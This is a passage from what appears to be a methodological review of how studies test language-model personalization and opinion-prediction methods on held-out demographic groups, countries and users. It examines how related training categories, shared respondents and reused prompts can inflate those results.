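Very broad pretraining can also substitute for training on closely related classes. In the bird test, Sbai and colleagues removed from their large pool every class that contained one of the images most similar to the test images. Training on all 5,704 remaining classes gave 90.9% accuracy, slightly more than training on 100 other bird species, but used over a thousand times as many images. The result shows that a model can do well on a new category without a training set designed to resemble it. It doesn't prove that breadth alone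 was enough, because some birds may have remained in the pool.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model helps to separate what fine-tuning added from what the base model could already do. Wei and colleagues made this comparison throughout, and found that FLAN, their fine-tuned model, did better than its base model on most datasets but on only three of seven tests of common sense and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). Without the comparison, a decent score on the other four might have been mistaken for successful transfer from fine-tuning.

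Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model has several limits. The two models may need different prompts. Wei and colleagues gave the base model GPT-3's prompts because the base model handled instructions poorly, so part of the measured gain could come from the difference in prompting. On BoolQ, the base model already did well, which left less room for improvement. Subtracting the base model's score also doesn't remove the effect of related categories in the fine-tuning data. If a method trains on Liberals and improves by 10 points on Democrats, we can't tell from the base model's score how many of those points came from the overlap between the two groups.

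The gain can also depend on pretraining. Fine-tuning may work mostly by making existing knowledge easier to use, in which case it will add little where that knowledge is missing. FLAN's fine-tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the two largest models but reduced it for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Suppose an adaptive method raises accuracy from 70% to 78% for a group that the base model knows well, and from 55% to 56% for one it hardly knows. Both groups were absent from fine-tuning, and both comparisons with the base model are correct. Even so, a test that included only the first group would overestimate the second group's gain by a factor of eight.

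## Overlapping demographic groups and neighbouring countries

Pollsters ask many groups of people the same questions, so their surveys are convenient for testing adaptive methods. In 2023 Zhao and colleagues tested Group Preference Optimization on two datasets of survey answers, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. OpinionQA comes from the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults that the Pew Research Center surveys in about 20 "waves" a year. GlobalOpinionQA combines Pew's international surveys with the World Values Survey. Zhao and colleagues used 22 US groups and 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, and 14 countries and 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA.

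The language models they used are long outdated, but later researchers have kept the same groups. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, trained models on the same 22 and report each group's share of the respondents in a 2021 wave:

| Attribute | Groups and their share of respondents |
|---|---|
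| Region | Northeast 17.2%, South 37.8% |
| Education | College graduate or some postgraduate study 24.2%, less than high school 5.2% |
| Sex | Male 44.3%, Female 54.6% |
| Race or ethnicity | White 66.1%, Hispanic 15.2%, Black 9.6%, Asian 4.8% |
| Income | 100,000 dollars or more 21.8%, less than 30,000 dollars 21.3% |
| Party | Democrat 35.1%, Republican 29.1% |
| Ideology | Moderate 38.3%, Conservative 22.6%, Liberal 20.0% |
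| Religion | Protestant 40.8%, Jewish 2.0%, Hindu 0.9%, Muslim 0.7%, Atheist 0.6% |

### Near-synonyms, complements and shared respondents

Democrats and Liberals are nearly interchangeable on most political questions, and so are Republicans and Conservatives. But Democrats and Liberals overlap less than Gallup's figures suggest, because OpinionQA puts people who call themselves "very liberal" in a separate group, which is not one of the 22 groups. In the 2021 wave, Liberals made up at most 57% of Democrats.

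Male and Female are complements, so one group's answers can be calculated from the other's and the overall average. If 60% of all respondents choose an answer and 64% of men do, then about 57% of women must have chosen it. The network doesn't receive the overall average, but it can estimate it from its training groups. White is nearly a complement of Black, Hispanic and Asian combined. The two parties are weaker complements, since more than a third of respondents belong to neither.

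The average respondent also belongs to about five of the 22 groups, since the shares in the table add up to 512%. Suppose 15% of respondents are both Liberal and Democrat, which would make them 43% of Democrats and 75% of Liberals. Even if the remaining Democrats and the remaining Liberals had unrelated opinions, the two groups' averages would have a correlation of about 0.57. (This assumes that opinion varies equally, and independently, among the people in both groups and the people in only one.) The real correlation is probably higher, because the remaining members of both groups tend to lean the same way.

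Holding out a group therefore doesn't keep its members out of training. For example, a Democrat might belong to four other groups on the list. If the researchers draw nine training groups at random and Democrat isn't one of them, there is still a 92% chance that at least one of the other four is. With 13 training groups, the chance is 99%. With 18, it is certain, because only three other groups are left out.

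### New Zealand, Australia and twelve other countries

The 14 countries are Nigeria, Egypt, India, China, Japan, Germany, France, Spain, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand. They share no respondents, and one country's answers cannot be calculated from another's by subtraction, so only similar opinions can connect them.

Zhao and colleagues chose countries from several continents to get a broad range, which should have made the countries less alike. But they often took two or three from the same part of the world. The list includes both New Zealand and Australia, and both the United States and Canada. Argentina appears with its neighbour Brazil and with Spain, to which it is related by language and settlement, the kind of tie behind Galton's problem. Nigeria has no close relative on the list, since the only other African country is Egypt, on the far side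 of the Sahara.

### The chance that a relative is in training

The training shares of 40%, 60% and 80% come to 8.8, 13.2 and 17.6 of the 22 groups, which round to 9, 13 and 18. For the 14 countries, they come to 5.6, 8.4 and 11.2, which round to 6, 8 and 11.

If a random split puts Democrat in the test set, the k training groups are a random draw from the other 21, so the chance that Liberal is among them is k/21. Likewise, if New Zealand is held out, the chance that Australia is among k training countries is k/13.

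| Categories | Number in training | Chance that the relative is in training | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US groups | 9 of 22 | 43% | 0.920 |
| US groups | 13 of 22 | 62% | 0.926 |
| US groups | 18 of 22 | 86% | 0.946 |
| Countries | 6 of 14 | 46% | 0.798 |
| Countries | 8 of 14 | 62% | 0.820 |
| Countries | 11 of 14 | 85% | 0.799 |

Rounding down instead would give 8 and 17 training groups in the smallest and largest American splits, and chances of 38% and 81%.

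These figures count only one relative per category, so they understate how often a held-out category has at least one relative in training. If either of two groups counts as a relative of Democrat, the chance that at least one is in training rises to 69%, 87% and 99%. Canada and the United States could also count as relatives of New Zealand. With 11 training countries, at least one of New Zealand's three English-speaking relatives is always in training, because the test set can hold only two of them.

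### Two explanations for the rising scores

For the American groups, the alignment score is 1 minus the average distance between predicted and actual answers, measured as a fraction of the answer scale's length. On a question with four ordered options, a score of 0.946 means that the predicted answers would have to move by an average of 0.16 of a step to match the real ones. The country scores use a different measure, because the answer options for many of those questions have no natural order, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The caption of the table with the country scores names both datasets, but the scores are almost certainly for countries, since the same method and language model got 0.946 on the American groups at the 80% split, where this table has 0.799.

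On the American groups, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by a third, from 0.080 to 0.054, as the training share rose from 40% to 80%. One explanation is that training on more groups makes the network better at learning a new one. This is the intended benefit of meta-learning, and it should carry over to unfamiliar groups. Another explanation is that the held-out groups had more related groups in the training set, an advantage that would disappear for a group with none.

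In the Gaussian model, raising the chance of a relative from 43% to 86% would lower the squared error by 13% with 15 context examples, and by 38% with none. This is only a rough guide to how much relatives could contribute, because the right settings for this survey are unknown and the paper's measure isn't a squared error. Relatives could account for a small part of the improvement or for most of it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to keep the number of training groups fixed and vary only whether Liberal is one of them.

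The rise in group scores could also be due to chance, because the test set shrinks from 13 groups to four as the training set grows. The rise between the 40% and 60% splits is smaller than the variation between random seeds. Country scores show no steady rise, even though the probability that a test country has a relative in the training set rose just as much. This lack of a rise is weak evidence against either explanation, because the largest split has only three test countries per seed.

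The group's name seems to contribute little to the predictions. When Zhao and colleagues gave the network a description of each group along with its context examples, the three American scores fell to 0.900, 0.916 and 0.926. They suggest that the small network has too little world knowledge to use a name. If data from Liberals helps the network predict Democrats' answers, it is probably because the two groups answer the context questions similarly.

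### Familiar questions and a missing baseline

Every group answers the same questions, so these tests measure how well the method adjusts known answers to a new group and provide no evidence of how it performs on new questions.

Two very simple predictors can be used with data of this kind. One predicts the training groups' average answer for every held-out group. The other, the nearest-category baseline, compares the held-out group's 15 context answers with those of each training group and copies the answers of the closest match. Zhao and colleagues included neither among the seven baselines they compared with their method. One of the seven splits the answers equally between the options, three prompt or query an unchanged language model, and two train a separate model on each held-out group's context examples. Only the seventh, which fine-tunes the language model across many groups, learns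 from the training groups' answers.

The new method's large lead over the first six could therefore come partly from training on other groups' answers to the test questions. Its 7.1% lead over the seventh on the American groups is better evidence, because both methods trained on the same groups. Even so, the new method may just be better at using answers from related groups.

Some of the paper's other results are harder to attribute to related groups in the training set. Nigeria, the only country with its own graph, is the hardest on the list to match with another country. The method still improved there with fewer than ten context examples and did better than the baselines. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on individual people, taking 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys and training on 40% of them. It again did best overall. No respondent was in both the training and test sets, although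 both sets of respondents answered the same questions.

### SubPOP and the "very conservative"

Suh and colleagues removed the overlap in questions between their dataset, SubPOP, and OpinionQA, using a text-similarity measure to detect questions that were in both. SubPOP's 3,229 training questions come from waves of the American Trends Panel that are not in OpinionQA. They fine-tuned language models to predict, from a question and a group's name, what share of the group would choose each answer. The model gets no context examples, so it has to base its predictions about an unfamiliar group on the group's name.

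After training on the usual 22 groups, Suh and colleagues tested one of the models, Llama-2-7B, on OpinionQA with those groups and 23 others. They measured how much of the gap to human answers the training closed:

gap closed = (distance before training − distance after) / (distance before training − human floor)

The human floor is the distance between a group's survey results and a random resample of the same respondents, which estimates how close a prediction could get given the noise in the survey. For the "very conservative" group, the distance between the predictions and the survey results fell from 0.208 to 0.107 with training. The floor was 0.026, so training closed 0.101 of the 0.182 gap, or 55.5%.

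Training closed 46.7% of the gap on average for the 22 training groups and 44.7% for four age groups, though none of the training groups was defined by age. The average for all 23 unseen groups was 43.1%, or 42.8% without the age groups. Taken alone, these averages suggest that the model does almost as well on new groups as on old ones. But many of the new groups have an obvious relative in training:

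| Unseen group | Closest training group | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | Conservative | 55.5% |
| Aged 18–29 | None defined by age | 54.8% |
| Very liberal | Liberal | 51.4% |
| Postgraduate | College graduate or some postgraduate study | 42.6% |
| Orthodox Christian | Protestant | 29.8% |
| "Other" race | None | 27.5% |

The two lowest results in the set are for Orthodox Christians and people of "other" race, neither of which has a near-synonym among the training groups. This fits the premise that scores rise with closeness to the training groups. Suh and colleagues suggest that "other" is hard to predict because it combines people of very different backgrounds, which is probably also true.

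Small groups are generally harder to predict because their survey results are noisier, so it is fairer to compare unseen and trained groups with similar noise. Training closed 36% of the gap on average for the four unseen groups with a human floor of 0.05 or more, and 43% for the four trained groups in the same range (Asian, Jewish, Hindu and Muslim). That difference is about 7 points, compared with 3 points for the larger groups. With four groups on each side, this is only weak evidence that some unfamiliar groups have a larger loss than the overall average shows.

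Closeness to a training group doesn't explain every result in the table. Training closed more of the gap for the very conservative than for Conservatives (44.6%), who were in the training set. This is probably because the untrained model was further off for the very conservative, which left more to correct, since the two groups ended at almost the same distance (0.107 and 0.103). The result for 18- to 29-year-olds is more impressive, because no training group is defined in a way that makes it resemble them.

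The training groups Male and Female together cover 99% of respondents, so they include nearly everyone aged 18 to 29. Only these people's answers under the label "18–29" were missing from training. It would be a harder test to hold out people whose answers were entirely missing from training, but the 22 groups leave no sizeable set of such people.

### Evidence that the model follows the label

A model could get closer to every group's answers just by learning how Americans generally answer surveys. To rule this out, Suh and colleagues asked the model for one group's answers and compared them with another group's real answers. If the group label matters, predictions for high-school graduates should match high-school graduates' answers best, those of people with some college slightly less well, and those of postgraduates worst.

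Disagreement between groups' real answers grows with the difference in their education. The fine-tuned model's predictions showed a similar pattern, but the untrained model's did not. The same was true for age, party and ideology. It was less true for race, because the fine-tuned model predicted the "other" group poorly.

This is good evidence that the label shifts the predictions in the right direction. But much of it comes from groups that lie between or next to those used in training. The training groups included people without a high-school diploma and college graduates, and three of the four unseen education groups fall between the two. "Very conservative" is one step beyond "Conservative". Age is the strongest case because the model was not trained on any age group, so it must have relied on knowledge from pretraining or on links between age and other traits.

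The comparison also doesn't measure how much of the 43% improvement depends on the label. A model could learn mostly about Americans in general, add a small correction for each group, and still produce the right pattern. Measuring the two parts would require scoring the model with a wrong label or no label and reporting how much of the gain remained.

### A low error without any demographics

In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on two OpinionQA waves to answer as a respondent with a given demographic profile. They compared it with a predictor that ignores groups and gives every respondent the same distribution of answers, taken from all the training respondents.

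Besides the accuracy of individual answers, they used two group-level measures. *Divergence* is the distance between the predicted and real answers of each group, and lower is better. *Profile correlation* compares the predicted and real ways in which each group departs from the overall answers, so a predictor that ignores groups should score about zero. On familiar questions the results were:

| Method | Divergence | Profile correlation |
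|---|---|---|
| Same answers for everyone | 0.0071 | −0.001 |
| Adapted version of SubPOP's training objective | 0.0075 | 0.077 |
| Untrained model | 0.1688 | 0.218 |
| New method of Ma and colleagues | 0.0679 | 0.329 |

The predictor that ignored demographics had the lowest divergence. Most groups answer most questions much like everyone else, so the overall average is already close to their answers. A low error on a held-out group is therefore poor evidence that a method has adapted to that group, even when no related group was in the training data.

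The second row doesn't show that SubPOP's own model ignores labels. Ma and colleagues used a different language model and put a respondent's whole profile in the prompt, but trained the model to predict the answers of only one of that person's groups, picked at random. Training this way does little to connect any one trait with the target. In SubPOP's original design, the prompt names the group whose answers the model has to predict.

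Ma and colleagues state that respondents belong to several groups, so estimates for different groups are not independent. They also tested on a wave with new questions, but describe it as "not necessarily an unseen-respondent test" because the same panel members may have answered the earlier waves. The same caution applies to SubPOP's results for unseen groups, since its training questions and OpinionQA come from the same panel. SubPOP was also tested on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs with its own respondents. Fine-tuning reduced the error there by about 40% compared with the best baseline, so shared respondents can't be the main source of the gains, but that test covered only the 22 groups used in training.

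For familiar questions, Ma and colleagues split the respondents into training and test groups, keeping each person in the same group in both waves. But the real distributions used for scoring include everyone in those waves, about 80% of whom were training respondents. The split therefore protects the measure of individual accuracy from leakage better than it protects the two measures in the table.

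Language understanding may not be necessary for this kind of test either. In *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, Suh, Moon and Chang (2025) built a model that never reads the questions and receives only a network of who belongs to which group and who chose which answer. It predicted new respondents' answers to familiar questions from a few group memberships and other people's answers, and it matched or beat fine-tuned language models with about a thousandth of the parameters.

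### Countries held out one by one or as a region

The same issues arise in cultural alignment, which aims to make a model reflect the values of different countries. Some studies, such as Ziaei's, hold out questions instead of countries, so the model trains on data from every country. Even so, Ziaei's best fine-tuned model predicted 57.9% of individual answers correctly, only about 5 points more than always guessing a question's most common answer across all countries (52.6%). Guessing the most common answer in each country would have scored 63.2%.

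Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped about equally on a held-out region, Africa, and on a scattered set of middle-income countries. The scattered set includes New Zealand, but Australia, a closely related country, stayed in the training data.

For some models, the gain from fine-tuning depended more on the questions than on the countries. On the African countries, fine-tuning raised the score of the Llama 3 8B base model by 0.090 on questions from the training set but by only 0.014 on new questions. Two versions of Vicuna also lost at least two-thirds of their gain on new questions, while the other four models kept about 70% or more. The models that lost most of their gain had probably learned how people elsewhere answered the training questions, but little that they could apply to new ones.

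Llama 3 8B Instruct was one of the models that kept most of its gain, but little of that gain was specific to the country. Its score for Africa on new questions rose from 0.589 to 0.783, and it still reached 0.751 when Cao and colleagues put a random country's name in the prompt. On familiar questions, between 57% and 88% of the gain remained after this change, depending on the model. The predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did. Cao and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies from the most similar training examples, and report that it generally did worse than fine-tuning.

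On new questions, the same Llama model did no worse on unseen countries than on familiar ones. It scored 0.777 on countries from its training set, 0.783 on the African countries and 0.784 on the middle-income ones. This may be because the model transfers well to new countries. Given the results with random names, it is at least as likely that the model has too little information about any particular country for leaving one out of training to lower its score.

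Geography may also be a poor guide to which countries are unfamiliar. Cao and colleagues checked how often the models picked each African country's most popular answer. On familiar questions, the models did best on Ethiopia and Nigeria, at close to 80%, although no country in sub-Saharan Africa was in training. On new questions, accuracy fell most in countries such as Egypt and Tunisia, which have Arabic-speaking neighbours in the Middle East. This may be partly because a popular answer is easier to guess where most people agree. But if geographic distance doesn't track difference in opinion, removing a continent from training doesn't guarantee a hard test, and researchers would need to compare the countries' actual answers to know how much they differ from the training data.

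## Unseen users drawn from the same pool

If every user comes from the same simulator or recruitment drive, a user held out of training can still have preferences that the training users have already revealed. Holding out whole users therefore may not prevent leakage, even though it avoids the shared membership that demographic groups can have.

### New mixtures of known reward models

Simulated users show this most clearly, because their preferences have a known source. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built a benchmark from 10,402 prompts, with responses to each from eight language models. Ten publicly available reward models scored every response, and each simulated user's reward is a weighted average of the ten scores:

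Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ,₁RM₁(x, y) + wᵢ,₂RM₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ,₁₀RM₁₀(x, y)

Each user's weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. If its parameter α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model. As α grows, the weights even out and the users become more alike.

A smaller version with three reward models, A, B and C, shows what is new about a new user. Suppose that A scores one response 2 points higher than another, B scores it 1 point lower, and C scores it 3 points lower. Each user's reward gap between the two responses is the weighted average of these three numbers:

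| User | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training user 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Training user 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Training user 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
| New user | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The new user is halfway between the first two training users, so the new user's reward gap is the average of theirs on every pair of responses. Any other mixture of A, B and C is also a combination of the three training users, though sometimes with negative weights. A method that has learned the training users' rewards therefore needs only two numbers to describe a new user, since the third weight follows from the other two. Two numbers would not be enough for a user whose tastes followed a fourth reward model, D, but this population has no such user.

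Bose and colleagues used all ten reward models to simulate 1,000 training users and 1,000 held-out users, with α set to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The expected sum of a user's squared weights, (α + 1)/(10α + 1), measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 1 when one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 when all ten have equal weights. For the three values of α, it is 0.99, 0.92 and 0.55.

At the lowest setting, then, almost every user is practically a copy of one of the ten reward models. About 100 of the 1,000 training users copy each one, which gives a typical held-out user about 100 near-twins in training. The table compares LoRe with a single reward model trained for everyone:

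| α | LoRe, seen users | LoRe, unseen users | Single model, seen users | Single model, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94.3% | 93.3% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| 0.01 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.0% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 93.1% |

These scores are good evidence that LoRe can work out a familiar mixture from nine context examples, but weak evidence that it would work for people in general. One reason is that LoRe assumes each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared components, which is true of these users by construction.

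New users from the same pool are the easiest kind, but testing on them can still expose a method that generalizes poorly. Bose and colleagues also tested variational preference learning (VPL), a 2024 method that encodes a user's past choices as a vector and gives it to a shared reward model. At α = 0.01, VPL scored 93.9% on seen users but only 84.1% on unseen ones, which is worse than the single model.

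VPL's original test on language-model preferences was easier still, because it had no unseen users. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, report that the same four simulated raters supplied the training and test preferences. Each rater cared about one of four qualities: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The method received two to eight of a rater's choices instead of the rater's name, so it had to identify which of the four known raters had made them.

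Personalized Soups (P-SOUPS), from 2023, also relies on a short list of traits. According to Zollo and colleagues, it divides preferences into a few easily observable dimensions and merges models trained on different ones. A test user might combine these dimensions in a new way, but the dimensions themselves would again be familiar from training.

Zollo and colleagues chose their design to encourage methods that learn from similar users. In one experiment, they simulated 10,000 earlier users and 1,000 test users, all with α = 0.05. For each test user, they found the 20 most similar earlier users and put three relevant examples from those users' histories in the prompt. With the best similarity measure, this worked slightly better than using the test user's own history, which was often irrelevant to the new prompt. The result applies to a service whose new users resemble its old ones. They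 do not claim that their simulated users closely match real people.

The distribution of the simulated population's answers to survey questions was fairly close to that of the US public, with a score of 0.839 out of 1, higher than any language model in the original survey study. But a population can match the public's overall answers without containing the combinations of opinions that real individuals hold.

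### Holding out whole reward models

A harder test would hold out the components as well as their combinations. Barreto and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a method with nearly the same weighted-sum design as LoRe.

In their first set of experiments, each simulated user either liked or disliked each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which allows 2¹³, or 8,192, different users. They trained on 20 to 100 of them and tested on 500 others, so training lacked most of the possible combinations but included the individual likes and dislikes. With 60 training users and a 70% chance of liking each feature, it almost certainly happened for every feature that some training users liked it and others disliked it. The method predicted 71% of held-out users' choices correctly with 10 context examples and 77% with 30.

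They also tested users from a different distribution. The held-out users liked each feature with probability 0.65, while the probability for the training users varied. The mismatch lowered accuracy, though much less for the adaptive method than for a single reward model. This change of population is real but mild, because it alters how common each taste is without adding new ones.

To test their method on components it had not seen in training, Barreto and colleagues treated whole reward models as users. They trained on all but one of the reward models, gave the method 50 of the remaining model's choices, and had it predict the rest. They repeated this for each of eight reward models on one dataset and each of the ten in PersonalLLM. In most cases their method matched or clearly beat both a single reward model and that same model with its last layer refitted.

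The eight held-out reward models were not fully independent of one another. Going by their names, six share a publisher with another model in the set, and two pairs each share a model family (Mistral or Gemma). The PersonalLLM set includes two Gemma reward models of different sizes from one publisher, and when the larger is the held-out user, the smaller is still used in training. Barreto and colleagues state that all of the reward models learned from human preferences, but they don't list the datasets, so even models with no visible connection may have learned from the same comparisons.

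They knew that reward models tend to agree, and removed every example on which two or fewer disagreed with the majority. With eight reward models, this leaves only examples that split them 5–3 or 4–4. Suppose a predictor guesses each model's preference by copying the majority of the other seven. On a 5–3 split, it is right for the five models in the majority and wrong for the other three, so its accuracy is 62.5%. On a 4–4 split, it is always wrong, because the other seven split 4–3 against the held-out model.

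The filter therefore prevents a method from scoring well by predicting what most of the reward models prefer. It doesn't prevent a method from copying the training reward model most similar to the held-out one, and a nearest-category baseline would have shown how well that alone would score. The filtered scores also don't estimate accuracy on ordinary examples, where most of the reward models agree.

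### Splitting PRISM and Reddit TLDR in half

Tests on real people avoid the artificial ingredients but usually still draw seen and unseen users from a single pool. Cai and colleagues tested their method, Meta Reward Modeling, on two datasets that Bose and colleagues had also used. PRISM has 1,287 eligible users, and Reddit TLDR has 40 annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, labelling nearly 4,000 pairs each. Both papers use the random half-and-half split described earlier, with 20 repeats.

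The table shows both papers' results. Each cell gives accuracy on seen users, then on unseen users. The Reddit TLDR results use 100 training examples per seen user.

| Dataset | Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Single reward model | 64.0% / 61.0% | 64.3% / 64.2% |
| PRISM | LoRe | 71.0% / 71.0% | 63.0% / 63.1% |
| PRISM | Meta Reward Modeling | – | 65.3% / 65.2% |
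| Reddit TLDR | Single reward model | 60.0% / 60.0% | 67.8% / 67.8% |
| Reddit TLDR | LoRe | 65.0% / 66.2% | 68.1% / 68.6% |
| Reddit TLDR | Meta Reward Modeling | – | 69.6% / 69.6% |

Unseen users score about as well as seen ones almost everywhere in the table. In the results of Cai and colleagues, the single reward model also has no gap between the two groups, even though it doesn't adapt to anyone, so similar scores don't prove that the other methods adapt well to new people. Any method that learns mostly what the whole pool has in common should score similarly on two random halves of it.

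A method's lead over the single reward model is a better measure of personalization. On unseen PRISM users, LoRe was 10 points ahead of the single model in the first paper and 1 point behind it in the second. Both papers describe nearly the same split, so something else in the set-up must account for the difference. Meta Reward Modeling led the single model by 1 point on these users, or by 0.7 points when it used the same underlying reward model as most of the other methods.

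The only visible gap for a single reward model, 3 points on PRISM in the first paper, may not be entirely due to training. Bose and colleagues also scored an off-the-shelf reward model that they had not trained on either half. It got 58.8% on the seen users and 57.3% on the unseen ones, so the seen users' choices may have been easier to predict, which would explain about half of the gap.

Newer work has kept the same tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses PRISM, Reddit TLDR and PersonalLLM, with the same settings of α. Its method represents each user as a probability distribution and sets the user's weights by that distribution's distance from several shared preference patterns. Lee, Kweon and colleagues argue that sharing these patterns helps users who have provided little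 data. This should be true of people who fit the patterns, but the method will also describe people who don't fit them as a mixture of the same patterns.

The researchers also dropped the least active people from both datasets before the split, including Reddit TLDR annotators with fewer than 50 labels. The unseen users are therefore as active as the seen ones, so a random split can't measure how well a method works for someone who uses a chatbot only twice.

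### What 20 test users can show

Reddit TLDR has far more labels than PRISM but far fewer people, and the number of people limits what a test can show about new users. Suppose that m test users label n pairs each. Let V be the average variance of a single right-or-wrong score for one user, and B the variance of true accuracy between users. The standard error of the average accuracy is

√((V/n + B)/m)

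More labels per user reduce only the first term. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound with the same structure for the difference between a model's average loss on a sample of raters and its average loss on the population they came from. If the number of raters is fixed, the bound stays above zero even with unlimited labels from each.

Cai and colleagues' results give a rough idea of B. An untrained reward model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across random halves of the 40 annotators. That is the spread to expect if accuracy varied by about 5 points between annotators, which makes B about 0.0025. V is about 0.22 at these accuracies.

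With Reddit TLDR's 20 test users and about 1,900 test pairs per user, the standard error is then 1.1 points. For PRISM, with 643 test users and about four pairs per user, it would be 0.9 points if users varied by the same amount. Reddit TLDR's estimate would therefore be slightly less precise, even though its test set has about 15 times as many labels.

Repeating the split 20 times means all 40 annotators are tested, which lowers the standard error to about 0.8 points, the minimum without new annotators. Comparisons between methods can be more precise, because every method is tested on the same annotators and a difficult annotator lowers every score. Even so, Meta Reward Modeling beats LoRe on unseen annotators by only 1 point, and by 0.4 points when both use the same underlying reward model.

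A sample of 40 people may also include no one with a particular unusual taste. If 5% of potential annotators have that taste, there is a 13% chance that none of the 40 do. PRISM is much less likely to leave out such a taste because it has hundreds of users, but an average over that many can hide low accuracy on the unusual ones. In one version of Meta Reward Modeling, average accuracy on unseen PRISM users was 64.9%, while accuracy for the worst-scoring tenth was 37.9%. Part of that difference is luck, since anyone with only a few test pairs can get a low score by chance. It would take more labels from these users to tell whether the method really fails for them.

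### New users and new prompts

A test can also have *item overlap*, which is the use of the same prompts, questions or responses for both training and held-out categories. As in the survey tests, a method may then need only to guess which training users the new user resembles. Shenfeld and colleagues separate new users from new prompts by dividing their data in two directions:

| | Prompts from training | New prompts |
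|---|---|---|
| Users from training | Training set | Validation set: known users, new prompts |
| New users | Calibration set: new users, known prompts | Test set: new users, new prompts |

The study puts 80% of its users and 80% of its prompts in training, so the training set has 64% of all the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and the test set has only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). With 84 simulated users and 100 prompts, the test set has about 340 answers from 17 users. Removing item overlap leaves much less data for testing, because the remaining 32% of answers, which pair training users with test prompts or test users with training prompts, can't provide the final score.

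Some overlap remains even in this design. The method learns a new user's weights from the calibration set, so its context examples concern prompts that the training users also answered. It can compare the new user with earlier ones on exactly the same pairs of responses. This comparison would be harder with a real user who brings their own questions.

The table also helps sort other tests. Zhao and colleagues' survey experiments test new groups on familiar questions. Bose and colleagues test PersonalLLM users on 1,000 prompts held out of training. In PRISM, participants have different prompts, so unseen users always come with new prompts.

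A single score for new users with new prompts doesn't show whether the new users or the new prompts are harder. That requires scores for several combinations of new and familiar users and prompts. In results from Cao and colleagues, one model scored lower on new survey questions than on familiar ones, but on the new questions it scored no lower for unseen countries than for familiar ones. If they had tested unseen countries only on familiar questions, they would have missed the drop on new questions.

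New prompts don't remove every similarity between training and test items, either. In PersonalLLM, the same eight language models wrote the responses to every prompt. A method could learn that a certain user likes the style of one of these models, which would help on every test prompt but might be useless for responses from a ninth model. Barreto and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their own experiments with simulated users. They had the method choose among 40 new responses to each prompt, from two language models whose output differed from the training responses. Held-out users still preferred its choices to those of a single reward model, and the advantage grew with the number of responses it could choose from.

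You can't reliably tell from a dataset's name who its users are. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several people's opinions of the same responses, which PRISM doesn't provide. They therefore had a language model simulate PRISM participants based on their profiles, and collected 50 opinions on each pair of responses. Their PRISM results are about simulated users, so we can't compare them directly with the results for real participants in the earlier table.

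### From simulated users to volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on people who had no part in creating its training data. They reused the reward components learned from their 84 simulated users, whose preferences all came from seven attributes such as length and formality. They showed each of 28 volunteers 30 prompts with two responses per prompt. The method learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. For the other 15, the volunteer chose between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalized revision of it. Volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

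Testing the method on real volunteers is a stronger test than holding out more simulated users, because the volunteers' preferences were not guaranteed to be combinations of the seven attributes. If the learned components had described only the simulator, the method would probably have had little success with real people.

The method also did better with held-out simulated users than with the volunteers, although the comparison is rough. Its win rate over the original model's responses was 83% after 10 answers and 85% after 20 with the simulated users. With the volunteers it was 67% after 15, so the advantage over an even split was about half as large. Some of this difference probably arises because a language model given two explicit traits is likely to judge more consistently than a person. But testing on simulated users alone would have greatly overestimated how often real people prefer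 the personalized response.

The wide interval, 9.6 points on each side of 67%, is appropriate for so few people. Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalized response while others were nearly indifferent, so the 420 choices aren't independent. If they were, the interval would extend only about 4.5 points on each side.

Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the 67%. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so they were a new but narrow source of users. The study also compared revised responses with unrevised ones, so some of the wins may have come from revisions that most people would like. Comparing each user's revision with one meant for a different user would help separate these wins from real personalization.

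The revisions varied only along the attributes that had defined the simulated users. A volunteer who cared mostly about something else, such as the accuracy of the answer, might have had no reason to prefer either response. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest this may be why some volunteers were indifferent.

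## Whether the gain comes from this user or from similar users

When people prefer a personalized response, the improvement may have little to do with them as individuals. Suppose a model reads six articles by a journalist, all about politics, and must then categorize the journalist's next article, about a government budget. The model might correctly choose "politics" over "business", but it would probably make the same choice after reading any other political journalist's articles. The model needs this journalist's own history only if the journalist categorizes budget stories differently from others who cover the same subjects.

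The risk of category leakage is greatest for a method that recognizes familiar types of user. A method that uses only the topic of a user's history may work for anyone, but its score is poor evidence that it has learned anyone's preferences. If a method learns a new user's habits from the history, its gain should carry over better to people unlike those in training.

### The wrong-user control

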